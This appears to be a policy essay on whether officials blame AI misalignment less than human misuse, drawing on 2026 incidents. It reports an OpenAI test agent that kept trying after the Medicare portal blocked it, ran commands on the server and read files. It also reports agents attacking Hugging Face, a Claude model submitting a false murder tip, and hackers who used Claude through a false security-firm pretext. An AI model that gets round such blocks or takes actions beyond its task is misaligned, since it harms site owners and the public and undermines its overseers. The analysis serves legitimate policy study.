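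More than half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so their opinions may have been unstable. Their support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Both surveys took place before AI agents could do much on their own. Local officials may also think differently from national ones. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier surveyed 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

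A more useful survey would cover misuse and misalignment separately, with one question about how much damage each would do and another about how likely each is.

### Agencies that need a suspect

A government might do more about the terrorist even if everyone in it judged the two blackouts equally severe and equally likely. After a terrorist attack on the grid, detectives look for the attacker, intelligence officers look for accomplices and prosecutors prepare charges. All of them have budgets, trained staff and a minister who must answer for their work. When an AI system cuts the power on its own, the police may have nobody to arrest, and the case may pass to an energy regulator that has never examined a model's aims.

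Budgets can reproduce this pattern even if no one exaggerates the damage. Suppose the police, the intelligence service, the army and the border force each propose a project against AI misuse, and one research laboratory proposes a project against misalignment. A finance minister who divides $100 million equally among the five projects spends $80 million on countering misuse and $20 million on countering misalignment.

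Agencies also influence what ministers hear. An intelligence service can name a group that wants to attack the grid and describe its members, but few public bodies can say what aims a particular AI model has acquired. Ministers will therefore probably receive more reports about misuse, and more detailed ones.

Criminal law adds to the imbalance because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde explain that the US Model Penal Code distinguishes acting with the purpose of causing a harm from merely knowing that the harm will follow. A prosecutor can't charge an AI, whatever its purpose, but could possibly charge its developer instead. Prochownik and colleagues point out that some forms of intent in German law cover people who foresee a harm without wanting it. Under such a rule, a developer who foresaw that its system might cut the power, and accepted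 this, might count as having intended the blackout.

Governments do have strong agencies for harms that nobody intended, though. Nuclear regulators, air accident investigators and flood authorities spend large sums on failures and storms. The institutional explanation therefore predicts neglect only of harms that no capable agency is responsible for. If it is right, a government could correct much of its neglect of misalignment by making a capable agency responsible for it, without changing how anyone thinks about blame.

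But the agencies may be products of the bias. The United States created its Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, when Americans were angry and frightened. If having human culprits to blame made the threat seem larger than it was, the department's existence would reflect that mistake long after the anger faded, even if all its current staff judged damage accurately.

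Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the blackout stories to police officers and to officials at a flood agency. If harm magnification is the explanation, both groups should estimate more damage from the terrorist's blackout. If only their jobs matter, both groups should estimate the same damage from each blackout, but the police should want to spend more than the flood officials on stopping terrorists.

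### Security, safety and control

Official priorities moved towards threats with human culprits in 2025. That February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement's examples of serious risks were the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person doing something wrong. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

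The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its own AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems. The stated priorities therefore included hidden misbehaviour by AI systems, but linked it to a foreign culprit.

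These priorities fit the idea that officials respond to culprits, but other explanations are also plausible. The word "demonstrable" suggests that officials wanted risks they could test, and in 2025 it was easier to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon than whether it would one day turn against its operators. "Safety" had also become associated with arguments about bias and free speech, which both governments wanted the institutes to avoid.

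The new name also doesn't show how the institute spends its time. When Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change, he said the institute's work would stay the same. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and Summerfield and colleagues were studying how to tell whether AI systems scheme. The institute was still researching misalignment, although the public description of its purpose barely mentioned it anymore. Perhaps ministers thought voters would find criminals and terrorists a more convincing reason to fund the institute than misalignment.

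The clearest official statement against the claim came from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on 30 November 2026. He called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. That danger doesn't require a terrorist or hostile state, so his appeal suggests that a head of government can take a threat seriously without a human enemy behind it.

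Burnham spoke after a year in which AI agents caused real harm, so his appeal isn't evidence that officials would have taken the danger as seriously beforehand. He also didn't say how much damage he expected from a loss of control, or whether he thought it worse than a terrorist attack. A prime minister who considers both threats grave can still overestimate one of them.

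## Whom did officials blame when AI agents caused harm in 2026?

Officials mostly blamed the companies that ran the agents. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, ministers described the agent as the intruder but directed their complaints, and later their proposed laws, at OpenAI. They treated the breach as serious even though they called the damage minor. This suggests that officials will act on a harm even when no human intended it. It doesn't show whether the same damage would have seemed larger if a human attacker had caused it.

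### What the agent did

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up total spending under Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. The fullest account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out as a timeline. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

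There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file, which it then read back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
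| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Many reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States.

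OpenAI found the breach while investigating other incidents. In July, during tests of its models' abilities, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and several other platforms. The company then searched billions of past runs for similar behaviour. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

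### "Relatively minor" but "unacceptable"

Ministers judged the damage separately from the agent's conduct and OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reports that Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive" but the situation "obviously unacceptable". He said the website had repeatedly blocked the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He also thought that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that emailing a public mailbox to do so was unacceptable.

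If anything, the ministers understated the damage. Marles said the Medicare system had "not been in any way compromised". Most security engineers would say that an agent running its own instructions on the portal's server had compromised that server, though the wider system may not have been compromised. He also described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare as "entirely normal", but the documents released later show that it had tried to get non-public data there.

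The ministers' remarks are consistent with the water experiment, in which people exaggerated only the losses caused on purpose. But the remarks are weak evidence of what the ministers privately believed, because the government ran the hacked portal and wanted to reassure people who depend on Medicare. In the released messages, staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so ministers were trying to manage publicity as well as judge the harm.

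According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Marles said the information had been behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed. "It was unintended. It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here," he said.

Marles saw the lack of human intent as a reason to worry more. This makes sense as a judgment about future risk. A government can try to identify and deter hostile hackers, but an agent doing routine research could break into any website that holds something useful. Marles did not think the lack of intent made the harm already done any larger.

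His description also makes it harder to classify the break-in as either a malfunction or a hostile act. No human wanted it to happen, but he and Albanese both described an agent that was refused and then chose a way around the refusal. They attributed a purpose to the agent but did not suggest that it meant to harm Australia.

### Who was the culprit?

Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told reporters about the conversation. He also said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post about the government's later response, quotes a press release in which officials blamed "a rogue AI agent" for infiltrating government websites.

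The government that called the agent "rogue" was also considering criminal liability for its developer. Critics fear that the word excuses companies, but it did not in this case. Ministers seem to have treated the agent as the cause of the harm and the company as responsible for it.

Two academics were blunter than the officials. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argues that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and holding its officers accountable. He thinks OpenAI could easily have prevented the hack, if necessary by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University says it is "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

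"Misaligned" is an accurate description of the agent, though McKay is right that the word can make a company's choices sound like bad luck. Misalignment can arise when training a system to persist until it finishes a task also teaches it to get past barriers that its developers wanted it to respect. Calling the agent misaligned explains what went wrong but doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

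Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie pointed out that an agent is not a legal person and so cannot hold intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI or one of its staff had the necessary intent or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult when the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen.

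### OpenAI before the committee

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Kwon began by apologising. He called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", but said OpenAI's response had not been good enough. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Altman had declined to appear. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that he would have attracted much more coverage than Kwon. Sunstein's Goldstein effect depends on a threat having a human face, and Altman may have made his own less prominent by staying away. Not every member treated the company as a villain. Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to spend 60 seconds persuading Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI.

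Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a poor reason for waiting 29 days after documenting a breach of a government server, but it isn't proof of a cover-up. OpenAI eventually reported the breach, and Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have found it otherwise. The government also took nine days to get the news from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office.

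The path model of blame helps explain why the delay caused so much anger. Ministers could condemn the delay as a deliberate human decision, because from August onwards OpenAI employees knew about the breach, could have reported it and chose to wait. The break-in involved no such decision, and people can disagree about whether an AI agent is eligible for blame at all.

When the victim is unlikely to discover a breach, punishing late disclosure may lead a company not to disclose it at all. A legal duty to report can reduce that temptation if the penalty is heavier for silence than for lateness and there is some chance of getting caught. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

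### An offence without intent

On 10 November, Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The plans include a new regulator and compulsory reporting of security breaches. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour by a deadline.

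The next day, it emerged that the government was considering making it a crime for an AI company not to take reasonable steps to stop its models from doing harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first.

Such an offence could avoid the problem Hattie identified. Under existing law, a prosecutor has to show that a person or company had the required intention or knowledge. Under the new offence, a court could ask whether the model did something harmful and whether its developer had taken reasonable steps to stop it. In the Medicare case, it might ask why OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the open internet, which is close to Walsh's complaint. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent their associates from bribing foreign officials.

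If the offence becomes law, officials will be able to hold someone criminally responsible for harms that nobody intended. But in November it was only under consideration, and the government did not plan to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have been charged by early December.

The breach was only one reason for these plans. The government had already been preparing national standards for AI and data centres, and many voters were wary of AI. In an August survey, before the breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity. Information Age wrote in its timeline that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, which seems about right.

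The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* did not place all the blame on OpenAI either. It has sections on reporting duties and criminal offences, but also on how agencies share information and how well the government protects its own systems.

### A false tip about a murder

The second case did even less damage. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting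 them.

The tip was marked as spam, but the police still stressed that these "cases involve real victims, grieving families", a quote that Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) put in its headline. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not tell them until 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, almost exactly as long as Australia had waited to hear from OpenAI.

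This was awkward for Anthropic because its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had told the Australian committee only a day earlier that the company would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The two statements may be compatible, because Orr was talking about breaches Anthropic knew of, and the 81 days include the time before it discovered the tip. But the police objected to slow detection as well as slow reporting, and a promise of prompt notice does little good if a company takes months to discover what its models have done.

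A person who gave police a false tip about a murder would have been an obvious culprit. Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence while knowing that you have none. It is unclear what "knowing" would mean for Claude, and nobody at Anthropic had asked for a false tip. But Anthropic had designed a test that let a model act on real websites chosen at random, so the case looks more like carelessness by the company than malice by anyone.

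### When the hackers were human

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations worldwide and had succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

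People set the criminal goal, so this was misuse, but the AI did most of the hacking, as it did in Australia. American legislators readily named the human attackers. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system to run nearly an entire operation. He asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and Logan Graham of Anthropic appeared at a hearing in December.

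Although the culprit was foreign, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, was more concerned about AI and the lack of rules for it than about China. He reacted by warning that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority.

Legislators treated Anthropic mainly as a witness. It could defend its conduct more easily than OpenAI could in Sydney, because it had detected the campaign, banned the accounts, notified the victims and published a report about two months later. Anthropic was also easier to see as a company whose product criminals had abused than as the source of the attack.

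| | Medicare breach | Philadelphia tip | 2025 hacking campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Non-public statistics and file names accessed | One false tip, marked as spam | About 30 organisations targeted and a few breached |
| Main culprit named | OpenAI, with the agent as intruder | Anthropic and its model | Hackers backed by China |
| Officials' language | "Relatively minor" harm, "unacceptable" conduct | Real victims, "unacceptable" delay | A foreign adversary, with some alarm about AI |
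| Action | Review, planned regulator and possible new offence | Public criticism | Congressional hearing |

### What the comparison can support

Officials can blame a company in place of an intentional human culprit. Australian ministers demanded answers from OpenAI and considered prosecuting it, and they didn't need to believe that the company wanted its agent to break in. Their reaction isn't surprising, since mock jurors and the participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments also blamed careless developers.

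Slow disclosure can also draw as much anger as the act itself, and perhaps more. The clearest example is Philadelphia, where police condemned the delay even though the tip did almost no damage. The Australian case is harder to judge because ministers used "unacceptable" for both. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Marles called both the breach and the delay "utterly unacceptable".

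The strongest policy response followed a breach that ministers called minor. This fits Friedman's finding that people's beliefs about how many deaths a threat causes only weakly predict how much they want the government to spend on it. Ministers may have judged the damage correctly and reacted to what the breach revealed about AI agents, or to OpenAI's behaviour afterwards. If so, harm magnification would have little to do with how seriously they took the breach.

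These cases don't show how much intent mattered, because they also differ in many other ways. The Medicare breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems, and novelty attracts attention. The victim was also the government responding to it. Australia was dealing with a foreign company, OpenAI, whereas American legislators were hearing from an American company, Anthropic, about an attack by a rival power. In late 2025 the US administration was also trying to limit state laws on AI, so the smaller response to the hacking campaign may reflect its opposition to regulation. Australia's response also came after a year of further incidents.

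The cases also involved too little damage to test the claim where it matters most. Officials who judge the loss of a few statistics calmly may still misjudge a blackout that kills forty people. None of the cases involved terrorism. Because terrorists want to be seen, they may provoke more fear than spies who try to stay hidden, even if both use the same AI model.

A fairer comparison would be between the Medicare breach and an attack in which foreign spies used an AI agent to take the same files from the same portal. If Marles had called that attack "relatively minor" too, it would suggest that intent didn't affect how he saw the damage. Kwon warned the committee that people with "different intentions" could use agents this way, so Australia may eventually face such a case.

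OpenAI's agents were again responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, and no human had wanted it, but the victim was a private company. Comparing American officials' reactions to that attack with the Australian ministers' reactions to the Medicare breach could help show how much of the anger in Australia came from the government being the victim.
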